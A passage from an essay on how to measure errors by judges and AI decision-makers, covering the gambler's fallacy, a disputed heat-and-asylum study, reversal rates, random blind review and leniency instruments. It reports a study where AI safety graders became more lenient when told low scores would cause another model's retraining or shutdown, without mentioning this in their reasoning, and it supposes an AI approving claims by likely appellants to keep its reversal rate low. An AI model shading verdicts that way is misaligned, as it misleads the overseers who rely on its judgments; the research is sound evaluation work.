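| Also requiring both decisions on the same day | 36,389 | −1.6 |
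| Also requiring the same type of proceeding | 23,990 | −3.3 |
| Same restrictions, after two grants rather than two refusals | 10,652 | −5.5 |

The average judge granted 30% of claims. With a 3.3-point effect, she grants about 31.0% after a refusal and 27.7% after a grant. If she would still grant 30% without the fallacy, it changes about 1.4% of her decisions, half of them into grants and half into refusals. This share is 2 × effect × grant rate × refusal rate, or 2 × 0.033 × 0.3 × 0.7. If her average could be different without the fallacy, at least about 1% of her decisions are wrong.

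To study loan officers, Chen and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in India, where officers assessed past applications in random order, six per session. When officers earned the same for approving good and bad loans, they were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. The effect nearly disappeared when bad approvals cost them money.

Consecutive cases can be related even when their order is random. Each session contained four good loans and two bad ones, though the officers did not know this. If one loan was good, three of the other five were good; if it was bad, four were. An officer who judged every loan perfectly would therefore be 20 points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Adjusting for the quality of the current loan removes this problem, and it reduced the 8.1-point effect only to 7.1 points.

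Baseball umpires provide the best evidence because a tracking system records where each pitch went, so researchers can check whether a call was correct, which they cannot do for asylum decisions. Among about 900,000 consecutive pitches that the batter did not swing at, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect was 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious ones.

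The gambler's fallacy may not explain the pattern. A good case may instead make the next one look worse by comparison, which Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out. An evaluator who only wants to count errors doesn't need to know the cause. An AI model that decides each case in a separate conversation can't be swayed by the previous case, but a grader that scores a batch of answers in one conversation might be.

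### Hot days and asylum grants

Court records contain many irrelevant facts, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that seems to affect decisions. In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) linked about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000–2004 to local weather. When the day was 10°F warmer, judges granted asylum about 1.1 percentage points less often, or 6.55% below the usual rate, even though they worked in air-conditioned buildings.

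Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in Heyes and Saberian's data. They had used weather data from Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia, and had taken the temperature for 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. Greenwich time instead of local time. Applicants had withdrawn or abandoned about 27% of the cases, so no judge had decided them. Correcting these errors and some weaknesses in the pollution data reduced the effect to 0.4 points, with a margin of error that easily included zero. When Spamann extended the data to 1990–2019, judges granted asylum 0.3 points more often on warmer days.

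He also found that the dates showed when the court closed a case, often after the last hearing. A judge who reserves her decision can choose when to file it. If judges do more paperwork on hot days, and reserved decisions are mostly refusals, then refusals will be more common on hot days even if heat doesn't affect what judges decide.

In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann* (2022), Heyes and Saberian accepted several corrections but reported that their main results were "qualitatively unchanged". They now left out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases. Many of these applicants had sought asylum from coercive population control, and Heyes and Saberian said judges decided such claims on different criteria. Without the Chinese applicants, the effect was again about one point.

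Roodman (2025) reviewed the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* and sided with Spamann. Chinese applicants had apparently been left out because judges were thought to have less discretion in their cases. But judges' grant rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for others, as Fischman had also found in New York. When Roodman applied the reply's method to Chinese applicants alone, heat seemed to help them considerably, which is hard to explain if judges had little discretion. Heyes and Saberian had also found that heat reduced grants of parole in California. Their revised estimate of this effect was 3.6 points for 2012–15, but when Roodman applied the same method to 2016–19, he got 0.4 points, well within the range of chance.

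Roodman concluded that the only viable explanation was what he calls filtration, meaning that researchers, referees and editors tend to put forward striking results and drop dull ones. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Heyes and Saberian's analysis included six measures of weather and three of air pollution. In earlier studies they had emphasized pollution and treated temperature as a background factor. Roodman thinks it plausible that they tested all nine measures and built the paper around the one with the strongest result. If nine unrelated measures have no effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test of significance is 37%. Choosing which years and applicants to include raises that chance further.

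Heyes and Saberian had checked that the temperature on the day before or after made no difference. Roodman points out that a chance result would fade in the same way, because a chance correlation is specific to the original set of temperatures.

The gambler's-fallacy study is open to the same suspicion, since its asylum effect grows tenfold as the sample shrinks. But Chen and colleagues' theory did predict larger effects among judges with moderate grant rates and after streaks, and they found the pattern in three unrelated occupations. I trust the asylum figures less than the umpire figures, but more than the temperature effect.

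### Federal judges and GPT models on the same files

Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher decides what varies. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o. They varied both the precedent and the description of the defendant, which produced four versions of the file in a 2×2 design. This tests whether judges respond to the precedent, which should matter, and to the description of the defendant, which should not.

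Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld the decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. An evaluator who read only those reasons would have missed what influenced the decisions.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports the opposite result for 91 students at elite US law schools, who followed precedent and ignored sympathy. GPT-4o had behaved like these students, so Posner and Saran tried to make it behave like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they edited, reports that they told the model to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts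 but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

For their second study, Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022). In the original experiment, 61 federal judges spent up to 50 minutes deciding which state's law applied to a car accident involving two states. Klerman and Spamann varied three things: the court hearing the case, the states where the accident happened and the parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Some judges had to apply an old rule that selects the law of the place of the accident, and others a modern standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

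GPT-5 chose the legally correct law 100% of the time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Since the correct answer varied between the two states, a judge who tossed a coin or always chose the law that helped the plaintiff would score about 50%. Spamann and Klerman did find some bias toward plaintiffs, and judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the old rule. The judges therefore made consistent mistakes as well as random ones. The 52% figure also depends on the assumption that the modern standard has one right answer in this case, which is easier to accept for the old rule.

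Sympathy had no detectable effect on these judges. In the war crimes experiment, only about 15 judges read about each defendant, so a gap of 45 percentage points would have a margin of error of roughly 30. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. The evidence that judges often fail to follow the law is therefore stronger than the evidence that sympathy is the reason.

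### Whether sympathy is an error

Posner assumes that experience improves judgment when he doubts that law students should be judges. He and Saran also say that applying rules strictly can produce unjust results, and that knowing when to depart from them may be part of a judge's skill. They accept that strictness could be useful where emotion might cloud a decision, but doubt there are many such cases. The columnist Jason Willick wrote in a Washington Post piece, excerpted by the University of Chicago Law School, that the result shows either judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom".

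The argument from experience is incomplete, because judges may be better than students overall and still have picked up some bad habits. If the judges in the war crimes experiment thought mercy was appropriate, they could have said so, though a judge who expects an appeal may have reasons not to.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object more broadly that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, so asking an AI model cannot remove the judge's choices. They also argue that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law has no democratic legitimacy. They are responding to judges and scholars who hope that models can supply objective evidence of what legal words mean to ordinary people. If Pruss and Allen are right, calling a fact irrelevant is also a value judgment, which an evaluator has to defend openly.

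The law often helps determine which facts are relevant. Federal judge Robert Pratt, whom Roodman quotes, explains that a sentencing judge must consider "the history and characteristics of the offender", so a sympathetic life story is relevant to the sentence. It is much harder to see why such a story should affect which state's law governs a car accident.

### Designing the test for an AI system

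Before running the test, an evaluator should list the facts she will change and write down how each may properly affect the decision. If she decides this only after seeing the results, almost any pattern can look reasonable.

| Kind of fact | Example | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Should not matter | The order of the options in the question | Any change beyond random variation |
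| Should matter | A binding precedent | No change, or a change in the wrong direction |
| May matter in one direction | Remorse at sentencing | A harsher sentence for the remorseful offender |
| Disputed | Sympathy for a party | None; she reports the size of the effect |

An evaluator should also test some relevant facts, because a model that refuses every claim would otherwise pass. She should fix the number of tests in advance. She can try 100 irrelevant facts on a model in an afternoon, and even if none has any effect, about five will appear significant at the 5% level.

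Next, she should check that the change does not add relevant information. For example, a new name for a defendant company may suggest that the company is richer, and a defendant's wealth can properly affect punitive damages.

Then she runs both versions of every file, and runs identical files more than once to measure how much the decisions vary when nothing in the file changes. Suppose a model decides 200 claims. Running the same files again changes 21 decisions. Changing the applicant from unsympathetic to sympathetic changes 28, only seven more, but 23 of those become grants and five become refusals. Random variation would split about evenly, so the model is biased toward sympathetic applicants. The net effect is 18 claims, or nine percentage points. By the half-the-gap rule, at least 4.5% of the decisions are wrong if every claim has a right answer.

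With that much random variation, a test on 200 claims would not reliably detect a bias smaller than about five points. An evaluator who finds no bias should report how large an effect she could have missed. More runs of the same file give a more precise result for that file, but only more files can show whether the result is general. Posner and Saran's first study used one appeal, so it shows only how GPT-4o handled that appeal.

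### What tests of AI have found

The simplest test is to reword the question. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes like the one about the trampoline, phrasing the question in nine ways. Some phrasings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same judgment under every phrasing.

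That number makes the models look more erratic than some of them were. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. The others included very small models and GPT-2, which dates from 2019. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Some of the phrasings also test whether a model can handle double negatives. The study is a good reason to vary the wording in any evaluation, but it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

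Legal argument is harder to classify, because a judge ought to respond to it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge who can't be persuaded denies the parties a fair hearing, while one who always sides with the better advocate isn't exercising judgment. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one judge had dissented. Stronger and weaker AI models wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. If a decision changes when only the advocate's ability changes, it depended on the advocacy as well as the case. They found that how persuadable a model seemed depended on whether it heard one advocate or two opposing ones, so evaluators should use opposing advocates to test how a model would behave in court.

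*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with published results for people. In a discrimination case, the models awarded 1.6 to 3.0 times as much compensation when the defendant was a prestigious company rather than an ordinary one. People awarded 3 times as much. An expert witness's university affected the models less than it affected people. But the models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher.

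Each of these comparisons uses one or two short stories and about ten runs of each version, so the differences between models are uncertain. The rating scale also hides some effects. In a story about an assault, one model gave the woman the maximum rating of 9 even in the version where nothing happened to her, so its rating could not rise when she was a victim. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several questions, and Liu left those results out. Evaluators should report refusals for each version, since a model that refuses more often in one version is treating the two differently.

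AI graders can respond to information about the consequences of their grades. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The graders usually became more lenient. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, labeling 33.1% of subtly harmful answers unsafe without the added sentence and 23.3% with the sentence about release.

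The 9.8-point drop is the largest of 72 comparisons, and Gupta and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on a setting that makes its answers vary at random, so part of the drop may be chance. The other two graders provide better evidence, because they ran on a setting that nearly eliminates this variation and still became 4 to 7 points more lenient on the same answers. However, the experiment had no version with an extra sentence about something harmless, so it can't show whether the graders responded to the consequences or would have changed their verdicts after any added sentence. Gupta and colleagues had expected the mention of release to make the graders stricter, which suggests the second explanation deserves a test.

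A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. The federal judges likewise never mentioned the defendant's character. In both cases the stated reasons did not reveal what had changed the decisions, so an evaluator has to change the fact and compare the verdicts.

### What a consistent model can still get wrong

A model could pass all these tests and still decide badly. It might respond to the right facts but give them the wrong weight, such as by treating a minor gap in an asylum seeker's story as proof that she is lying. If it treats all applicants this way, changing her name or the order of the questions will not reveal the error. The model might also react to an irrelevant fact that nobody thought to change, or only to a combination of facts that the evaluator changed one at a time.

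It might also hold a consistent but mistaken view of the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models were asked whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Both models were highly consistent, and no test with irrelevant facts could show which gave the better advice.

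## Using appeals and reversals as evidence of error

A judge's consistent mistakes are easier to find when someone else reviews the cases. Appeal courts do this every day and publish the results, so researchers often grade judges by their reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a higher authority overturns.

A reversal rate depends on which decisions count as reviewed. Until December 2012, people whom Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board had refused refugee status could apply to the Federal Court. One judge read the papers and decided whether the applicant had an arguable case. If so, a second judge held a full hearing. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, reports that about 65% of refused claimants applied and that about 6% of the applications eventually succeeded. The first judge let about 14% through. So the court overturned about 4% of all refusals, 6% of those challenged,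 and a little over 40% of those it heard in full. All three figures are accurate, so the Board could cite the lowest in its defense and its critics could cite the highest.

### Two judges who make the same number of mistakes

The choice of denominator can also change which judge looks worse. In this invented example, Judge Cole and Judge Dunn each decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. The losing side appeals half of each judge's wrong decisions. It also appeals 5% of Cole's right decisions and 30% of Dunn's, perhaps because lawyers are cheaper where Dunn works. Reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong decisions that reach them and 10% of the right ones.

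| | Cole | Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions appealed | 50 | 50 |
| Right decisions appealed | 45 | 270 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 45 | 45 |
| Right decisions overturned (on average) | 4.5 | 27 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 52% | 22.5% |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 5% | 7.2% |

Cole and Dunn are equally good judges, but Cole looks more than twice as bad as Dunn if we divide reversals by appeals, and Dunn looks worse than Cole if we divide them by all decisions.

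A third denominator counts only the appeals that reviewers decide on the merits. If Dunn's appeal court dismissed 200 of the 270 weak appeals without considering them, because they were late or hopeless, it would overturn 52 of the remaining 120 decisions. Her reversal rate would rise from 22.5% to 43%, even though none of her decisions had changed.

Real rankings are just as sensitive. In *The "full" method of measuring the Court's review of decisions*, Summers and Newman (2012) compared two ways of counting how often the US Supreme Court reverses the federal appeals courts (circuits). The usual method counts only the decision under review. But the Court often takes a case because circuits have answered the same legal question differently, so its ruling also shows which of the other circuits it agrees with. Summers and Newman count all of these decisions. They also count a reversal when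 the Court upholds a result but rejects the reasoning.

In the term that began in October 2011, the fuller count raised the number of decisions from 71 to 150. The Seventh Circuit's reversal rate was 66.7% by the usual count but 33.3% by the fuller one, among the lowest of the circuits. By the usual count, the Court's overall reversal rate fell to 61.6% from 73.1% in the previous six terms, which suggested that the Court had become less likely to reverse. By the fuller count, the rate had barely changed from 56%.

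The fuller count is better, mainly because it is larger. Seventy-one decisions across 13 circuits is an average of between five and six per circuit, so a single case can move a circuit far up or down the ranking. Neither method accounts for how the Supreme Court chooses its cases, and the Court has little reason to choose cases with clear answers.

### Which mistakes reach the reviewers

In the example, losers appeal the same share of each judge's mistakes, but real judges can affect who appeals. US immigration judges who order deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues are no more likely to be reversed, according to a Stanford News (2015) account of David Hausman's research. He explained that the strict judges also tend to decide quickly, before the immigrant has found a lawyer, and that people without lawyers often don't appeal, so the Board of Immigration Appeals never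 sees their cases. An evaluator who relied on reversal rates would conclude that the strict judges were as accurate as the others, even though their quick decisions help prevent the appeals that might show otherwise.

Settlement removes other mistakes from the record. If a trial judge makes an obvious legal error, both sides can predict that she will be reversed. Summers and Newman explain that well-informed parties with similar resources should then settle for an amount that reflects the likely reversal and drop the appeal, so the cases that go to appeal are mostly unclear ones. They infer that we can't tell in the abstract whether a 30% reversal rate is high or low, but they still think differences between courts are informative unless the mix of appeals demonstrably differs. The example of Cole and Dunn suggests the stricter rule that evaluators need evidence of similar mixes, because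 different mixes can produce a large gap in reversal rates between equally accurate judges.

Many cases also end before a judge makes a decision that could be appealed. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) reports that 70% of cases in the US district courts, the federal trial courts, ended without a final judgment between 1996 and 2016.

Finally, people rarely appeal decisions in their own favor. An applicant who wrongly receives asylum will not appeal, so the mistake appears in the appeals record only if the government does. Where only one side can appeal, or usually does, a judge can lower her reversal rate by ruling for that side more often.

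### When the reviewers are wrong or deferential

The Canadian Council for Refugees' *2017 Refugee Claim Data* shows how readily people read reversals as errors. By 2017, a new appeal division handled many refugee cases in Canada. It granted 33.2% of the claimants' appeals it decided on the merits. The commentary on the data treats these successful appeals as claims that the first officials had "wrongly denied".

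That would be right if the appeal division never made mistakes. To allow for them, let w be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn, and f the share of right decisions that they overturn. The reversal rate r is then

r = w × s + (1 − w) × f, which gives w = (r − f) / (s − f).

If reviewers are as accurate as those in the example (s = 90%, f = 10%), a reversal rate of 33.2% means that about 29% of the appealed refusals were wrong. If they overturn only 75% of wrong decisions and 25% of right ones, the same reversal rate means that about 16% were wrong. Neither estimate applies to refusals that nobody appealed.

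Many appeal courts don't decide the case afresh. Norris explains that Canadian Federal Court judges must ask whether the Board's decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct. They would usually refuse to consider a death threat that the claimant had not shown to the Board, because it concerns the danger she faces and not how the Board reached its decision. They can also overturn a refusal because the hearing was unfair, even if they think she is not a refugee. So reviewers can uphold a wrong decision or overturn a right one without making a mistake.

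The reviewers' own leanings also matter. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases* argues that the result of an asylum appeal in the US courts depends on the reviewing judges' specialization and ideology as well as on the law. Having several reviewers may help less than it seems. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* estimates that in the Swiss court for asylum appeals, where panels of three judges decide the cases, the chair alone determines the result in 45% of them.

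### Black and white judges in the US federal courts

A well-known finding about race shows how hard it is to interpret differences in reversal rates. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen 2015) found that appeals courts overturn Black federal district judges up to 10 percentage points more often than white ones. District judges decide cases alone, so each reversal concerns one judge's decision. Courts also assign cases more or less at random within each district, so its Black and white judges should receive similar cases.

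The 10-point figure comes from a sample of about 1,700 published appeals decided between 1996 and 2002. Sen also collected the reversal rates of 1,054 judges from 2000 to 2012, covering both published and unpublished cases. In that data, white judges were reversed about 31% of the time, and the gap was only 2 to 3 points. The smaller figure is the better guide to the overall gap because courts choose which decisions to publish.

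The difference affects Sen's most striking claim, that appeals courts would have upheld about 2,800 more decisions by Black judges if they had treated them like white judges' decisions. That figure applies the 10-point gap from published cases to all appeals. The fuller data contain 109 Black judges, and Sen puts the average at 196 appeals each. A gap of 2 to 3 points would therefore mean roughly 430 to 640 additional reversals.

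Even the smaller gap has several possible explanations. Black judges might make more mistakes, or appeals courts might be quicker to find fault with their decisions. Black judges might also be more liberal than the judges who review their decisions. Or the losing side might choose differently which decisions to appeal when the judge is Black.

Sen found no difference in the number of appeals and no significant difference in their subjects, although some circuits had too few cases on some subjects to detect a difference reliably. The appeals could still have differed in strength. The gap in reversals remained after she adjusted for the judges' education, professional experience and ratings from the American Bar Association. It was about 3 points among judges appointed by Democratic presidents and 1 point among Republican appointees, which could be because Black Democratic appointees are more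 liberal. But the gap was no larger when the appeals panels were more conservative, which is evidence against that explanation. Sen thinks the gap probably has several causes, possibly including unconscious bias among the reviewers.

Appeals judges have usually met the district judges whose decisions they review. If they reviewed decisions without knowing who wrote them, any part of the racial gap in reversal rates that disappeared could be attributed to how they treat Black judges, and any part that remained would have to come from the decisions themselves or from which ones were appealed.

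In the same data, race alone explained about 1% of the variation in judges' reversal rates. Adding each judge's district raised this to about half. Differences in reversal rates between judges from different districts may therefore reflect the districts more than the judges.

### Judges who try to avoid reversal

Most judges dislike being reversed, because it is embarrassing and they may have to reopen the case. This dislike may make them more careful, but Hübert uses a mathematical model to show that it can also make a judge with no personal bias favor the stronger party.

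In the model, a plaintiff sues a defendant, and the trial judge and the appeal court agree that there is one right result. The judge isn't sure what it is, and puts the probability that the plaintiff deserves to win at π. Whoever loses decides how much effort to put into an appeal, and more effort makes him more likely to find the judge's mistake, if she made one. Effort is harder for the plaintiff, for example because he can't afford lawyers as good as the defendant's. The judge gains δ if the case ends with the right result, whether through her decision or the appeal, and loses k if she is reversed.

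When π is 50%, an impartial judge has no reason to prefer either side, but the defendant would mount the stronger appeal. If k is larger than δ, she would rather have an undetected mistake than a corrected one, so she rules for the defendant and leaves the appeal to the party less likely to expose a mistake. If k is smaller than δ, she rules against the defendant and relies on him to find any mistake.

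The effect can be small. In one of Hübert's illustrations, the judge dislikes reversal six times as much as she values a right result, and effort is almost twice as burdensome for the plaintiff as for the defendant. Solving the model with these numbers shows that she rules for the plaintiff only if she is at least 56% sure that he deserves to win, instead of 50%. The bias affects close cases, where an evaluator would find it hardest to notice.

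Hübert's model shows that a reversal rate could fall because judges make fewer mistakes or because their mistakes hurt people who are less able to appeal. It doesn't show how many judges do the second. An AI decision-maker that a company tuned to keep its reversal rate low could do this too, by approving the claims of people who are likely to appeal, whether or not those claims had merit.

### Counting opinions and citations instead

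Some researchers have tried to grade judges without relying on reversals. In *Who Would Win a Tournament of Judges*, Choi and Gulati (2003) compared 98 federal appeals judges to test politicians' claims that their Supreme Court candidates were the best qualified. They scored the judges on productivity, measured by published opinions; quality, measured by citations of those opinions by other judges and scholars; and independence from colleagues and political sponsors.

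In Choi and Gulati's draft figures, the average judge published 98 opinions in three years. Judge Richard Posner, the father of Eric Posner, published 269. Seven of the ten most productive judges, including Posner, sat on the Seventh Circuit and the other three on the Eighth, which suggests that some courts publish more of their decisions. Choi and Gulati therefore raised every judge's total by the gap between the average on that judge's circuit and the average on the Seventh. Posner stayed first, but only two of the top ten now came from the Seventh Circuit and none from the Eighth.

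Posner is one of the seven. It isn't obvious which ranking is fairer. Choi and Gulati point out that Posner and his colleagues may have created their circuit's habit of publishing, in which case the adjustment takes away credit they earned.

Baker, Feibelman and Marshall (2009), in *The Continuing Search for a Meaningful Model of Judicial Rankings*, criticize a later ranking of state supreme courts that Choi, Gulati and Eric Posner produced by similar methods. They compare it to ranking seafood restaurants by their distance from the highway. Distance is easy to measure, but it is a small part of convenience, which is itself a small part of what makes a restaurant good. A ranking might also encourage restaurants to move closer to the highway instead of improving the fish.

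Baker and colleagues raise similar objections to Choi and Gulati's individual measures. A court that publishes fewer opinions may decide its cases faster. Opinions on common kinds of dispute attract more citations than equally good opinions on rare ones. A judge who often disagrees with her colleagues may be independent or just difficult to work with. The scores don't measure fairness or integrity. Choi and Gulati accept that their measures are rough, but argue that the measures only need to force politicians to explain why they prefer a low-ranked candidate. Baker and colleagues reply that the public will remember the rank and not the explanation.

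A judge could publish many influential opinions and still decide most of her cases wrongly, so influence is a poor measure of error. Reversals are imperfect evidence, but a reversal at least means that someone examined the decision and rejected it.

### Testing one judge's decisions with another's

Norris found a way to use second opinions without assuming that the second judge is right. The method relies on the two stages of review in Canada's Federal Court.

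Two first-stage judges might each let through 14 of every 100 applications. If eight of the first judge's 14 win before the second-stage judges, and only five of the other's do, the first judge is better at picking out strong cases. This holds even if the second-stage judges make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to accept a strong case than a weak one.

This avoids the main problem with ordinary reversal rates. Refused claimants decide whether to apply before they know which judge they will get, so they can't apply more often against one judge than another. Every application that the first judge approves goes to a hearing.

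The method needs several assumptions. Assignment must be as good as random at both stages. At the first stage, judges take turns on duty and receive all the files that have built up. Norris found that their leniency was unrelated to features of the cases that predict success. The second judge must also decide independently of the first. He can find out who approved the application, but judges told Norris that they rarely check. Both judges must also look for much the same thing, which is plausible because the first judge asks whether the applicant has an arguable case to put to the second.

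Norris estimated that two judges who approve the same share of applications disagree on 13.2% of them, and that each would reject about 58% of the other's approvals. These figures imply that each judge approves about 11.5% of applications. If both approved that share at random, they would disagree on about 20% of applications, so their estimated disagreement rate is only about a third lower than chance would produce.

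A later version of the study drops the assumptions about the shape of the judges' errors and instead calculates a lower bound on disagreement. It finds that judges disagree on at least 17% of applications, while approving 14% on average. The 17% also includes disagreement between strict and lenient judges, which is one reason it is higher. Earlier methods, including Fischman's bounds, would have given a lower bound of only about 7%. The later version also finds that monotonicity fails in this court, meaning that strict judges approve some applications that more lenient ones would refuse.

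Some evidence suggests that the estimates measure something real. Judges who scored well tended to do well in a survey of refugee lawyers. Judges also became more consistent with experience, mostly in their first year. Norris also checked whether particular pairs of judges agreed more often than their individual records would predict, as they should if they shared a view of the law. He found no significant sign of this, which suggests that the judges were misjudging cases more than disagreeing about principles.

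His most dramatic estimate is less certain. He calculates that if every applicant had received a full hearing, 19.4% would have won instead of 6%, a difference of about 7,700 families between 1995 and 2012. But most judges grant hearings to between 7% and 24% of applicants, and none grants them to nearly everyone, so the estimate depends on a model of how the other applicants would have done.

The strength of a case, as Norris uses the term, is also in effect the judges' average view of it. If the other judges all undervalue a certain kind of evidence, a judge who weighs it properly will look inconsistent.

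### Overrides and appeals of AI decisions

AI decision-makers leave similar records when employees override their recommendations or people appeal their decisions. Suppose a health insurer's program refuses 10,000 claims, patients appeal 1,000 of the refusals, and the insurer overturns 800. The 80% reversal rate makes the program look bad, but a defender could answer that only 8% of all its refusals were found to be wrong. Even if the reviewers never make mistakes, the program's error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,000 refusals.

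The records also omit claims that the program approved but should have refused, since no patient will appeal those. Similarly, when a program removes posts from a social network, users complain if it deletes something harmless, but the author of a harmful post that it leaves up has no reason to complain.

Overrides have a different weakness, which is that the employee usually sees the program's recommendation before deciding, and agreeing is often less work. A low override rate can therefore mean that the program is accurate or that nobody is checking it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because people sometimes override good recommendations, as judges do with risk scores.

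Norris's method could help with AI systems that screen cases for human review. For example, a social network could assign posts at random to two programs that each flag 5% of them for human moderators. If the moderators confirm more of the first program's flags, it is the better screener at that level of strictness, even though the moderators make mistakes. This holds only if the moderators don't know which program flagged a post and don't share one program's blind spots more than the other's. The second condition would fail if the company had trained one program on the same moderators' past decisions.

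### Reviewing a random sample blind

The insurer could learn much more by choosing which decisions to review instead of waiting for patients to appeal. If it reviewed a random 300 of the 9,000 refusals that nobody appealed and overturned 60 of them, it could estimate that about 1,800 of the 9,000 were wrong. Adding the 800 successful appeals gives 2,600 wrong refusals, or 26% of all refusals, with a margin of error of about four points. It could also review a random sample of approvals to estimate how many of those were wrong. Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, similarly proposes that the Board of Immigration Appeals review a random sample of cases in addition to those that immigrants appeal.

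Random review would also treat Cole and Dunn equally. If the reviewers from that example looked at all 1,000 decisions by each judge, or a large random sample, they would overturn 18% for both judges. The true error rate is 10%, but for every 1,000 decisions the reviewers would overturn 90 right ones as well as 90 wrong ones. An evaluator who knew how often the reviewers erred could recover the 10% with the earlier formula.

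The reviewers should decide each case from the file, without knowing the original decision or who made it. This prevents them from deferring to a colleague or being harder on one they dislike. With AI, the evaluator should also remove the written reasons, since their style may identify the program. The reviewers need the same evidence as the original decision-maker, because otherwise the two may disagree because they had different information rather than because one judged better.

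Blind random review works less well if the reviewers make more mistakes than the AI. Suppose an AI gets only 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the reviewers are as accurate as before. They would overturn 18 of the wrong decisions and 98 of the right ones. The AI's reversal rate would be 11.6%, almost six times its error rate, and 84% of the reversals would be mistakes.

The evaluator can look for this by having two reviewers decide each case separately. With these error rates, the reviewers would disagree with each other on 18% of cases, but each would disagree with the AI on only 11.6%. If everyone's mistakes are independent, this pattern shows that the AI is more accurate than the reviewers. But an AI trained on the reviewers' past decisions might produce the same pattern by copying their mistakes. Giving the reviewers more time, or better evidence than the AI had, would help distinguish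 these explanations, though it would also change what the comparison measures.

Deference produces the opposite error. If reviewers can see the AI's decision and accept it without checking half the time, they will overturn only 9% of the decisions of an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, and 13% of the decisions of an AI that is wrong in 20%. Under blind review, the first AI's reversal rate would be 18%, so the second AI would look better with deferential reviewers than the first would with blind ones. Reversal rates from different companies are therefore hard to compare unless their reviewers work under the same conditions.

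An evaluator can measure reviewers' deference to an AI with a version of the irrelevant-fact test. She gives the same files to two groups of reviewers, telling one group that the AI approved the claim and the other that it refused. If 70% of the first group approve and only 40% of the second do, the AI's supposed decision is influencing them, and they can't serve as an independent check on the AI.

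On a contested task, a reviewer may disagree with a decision and still think it defensible. The Canadian court therefore asks whether a decision was reasonable, but its judges have to read the decision first, which encourages them to defer to it. An evaluator can avoid this by asking reviewers, before they see the AI's answer, to mark every answer they would accept, and counting an error only when the AI's answer is not among them.

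## Using differences in leniency to learn what decisions cause

A reviewer can say whether a judge should have detained a defendant, but not what the detention did to him. He may have lost his job because of it, or had a harder time preparing his defense. Comparing detained defendants with released ones doesn't show the effect of detention, because judges tend to detain people whose prospects were already worse.

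Economists get around this problem by using the differences between judges. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random and one judge detains more of them than another, then whether some defendants go to jail depends on chance. The assigned judge's leniency can then serve as an instrument, which is a source of chance variation in a decision that affects the outcome only through that decision.

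A leniency instrument measures the effect of a decision in cases on which decision-makers would disagree. It doesn't measure the effect on defendants whom every judge would detain or every judge would release. It also doesn't directly measure how well judges decide. Even if detention makes people less employable, a strict judge may still have been right to detain them.

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey reported that, among the judges they studied, who received cases at random, the harshest imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that have since used such differences to measure the effects of decisions in areas from foster care to bankruptcy.

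### Two code reviewers

The calculation is easiest to follow with two decision-makers. Suppose a software company sends each proposed change to its code at random to one of two AI reviewers, and releases whatever that reviewer approves. The lenient reviewer approves 80% of changes and the strict one 60%. Incidents, such as outages, follow 5% of all changes submitted to the lenient reviewer and 4% of all those submitted to the strict one. The formula is

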